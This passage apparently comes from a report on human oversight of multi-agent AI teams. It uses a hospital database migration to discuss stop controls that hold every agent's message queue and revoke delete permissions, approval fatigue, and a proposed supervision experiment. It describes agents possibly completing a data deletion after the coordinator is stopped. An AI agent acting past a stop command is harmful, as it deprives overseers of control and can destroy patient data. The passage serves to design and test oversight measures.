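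A stop control also has to work on the whole team. In the software that Srinivasan and colleagues used, messages wait in a queue for each agent, and a new message wakes an idle agent. If the hospital's agents ran on a system like this, stopping only the coordinator could leave a queued message that triggers the deletion a minute later. A dependable stop would hold every queue and withdraw all five agents' permission to delete. It would also have to leave the hospital with one database that staff can safely use, because stopping halfway through the copy might leave new appointments in one system and old ones in the other.

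The number of approval requests also matters. If the team asks for approval 40 times an hour and each decision takes 90 seconds, the operator has no time for anything else and will soon approve without looking. If the team asks only before deleting data or writing to patients, the operator may have two decisions a day and can spend ten minutes on each.

Researchers could test this reply directly by having people supervise the hospital's team through either a long transcript or a display attached to the deletion request. They would make the copy incomplete in half the runs, then count how many bad deletions people stopped and how many good ones they delayed.
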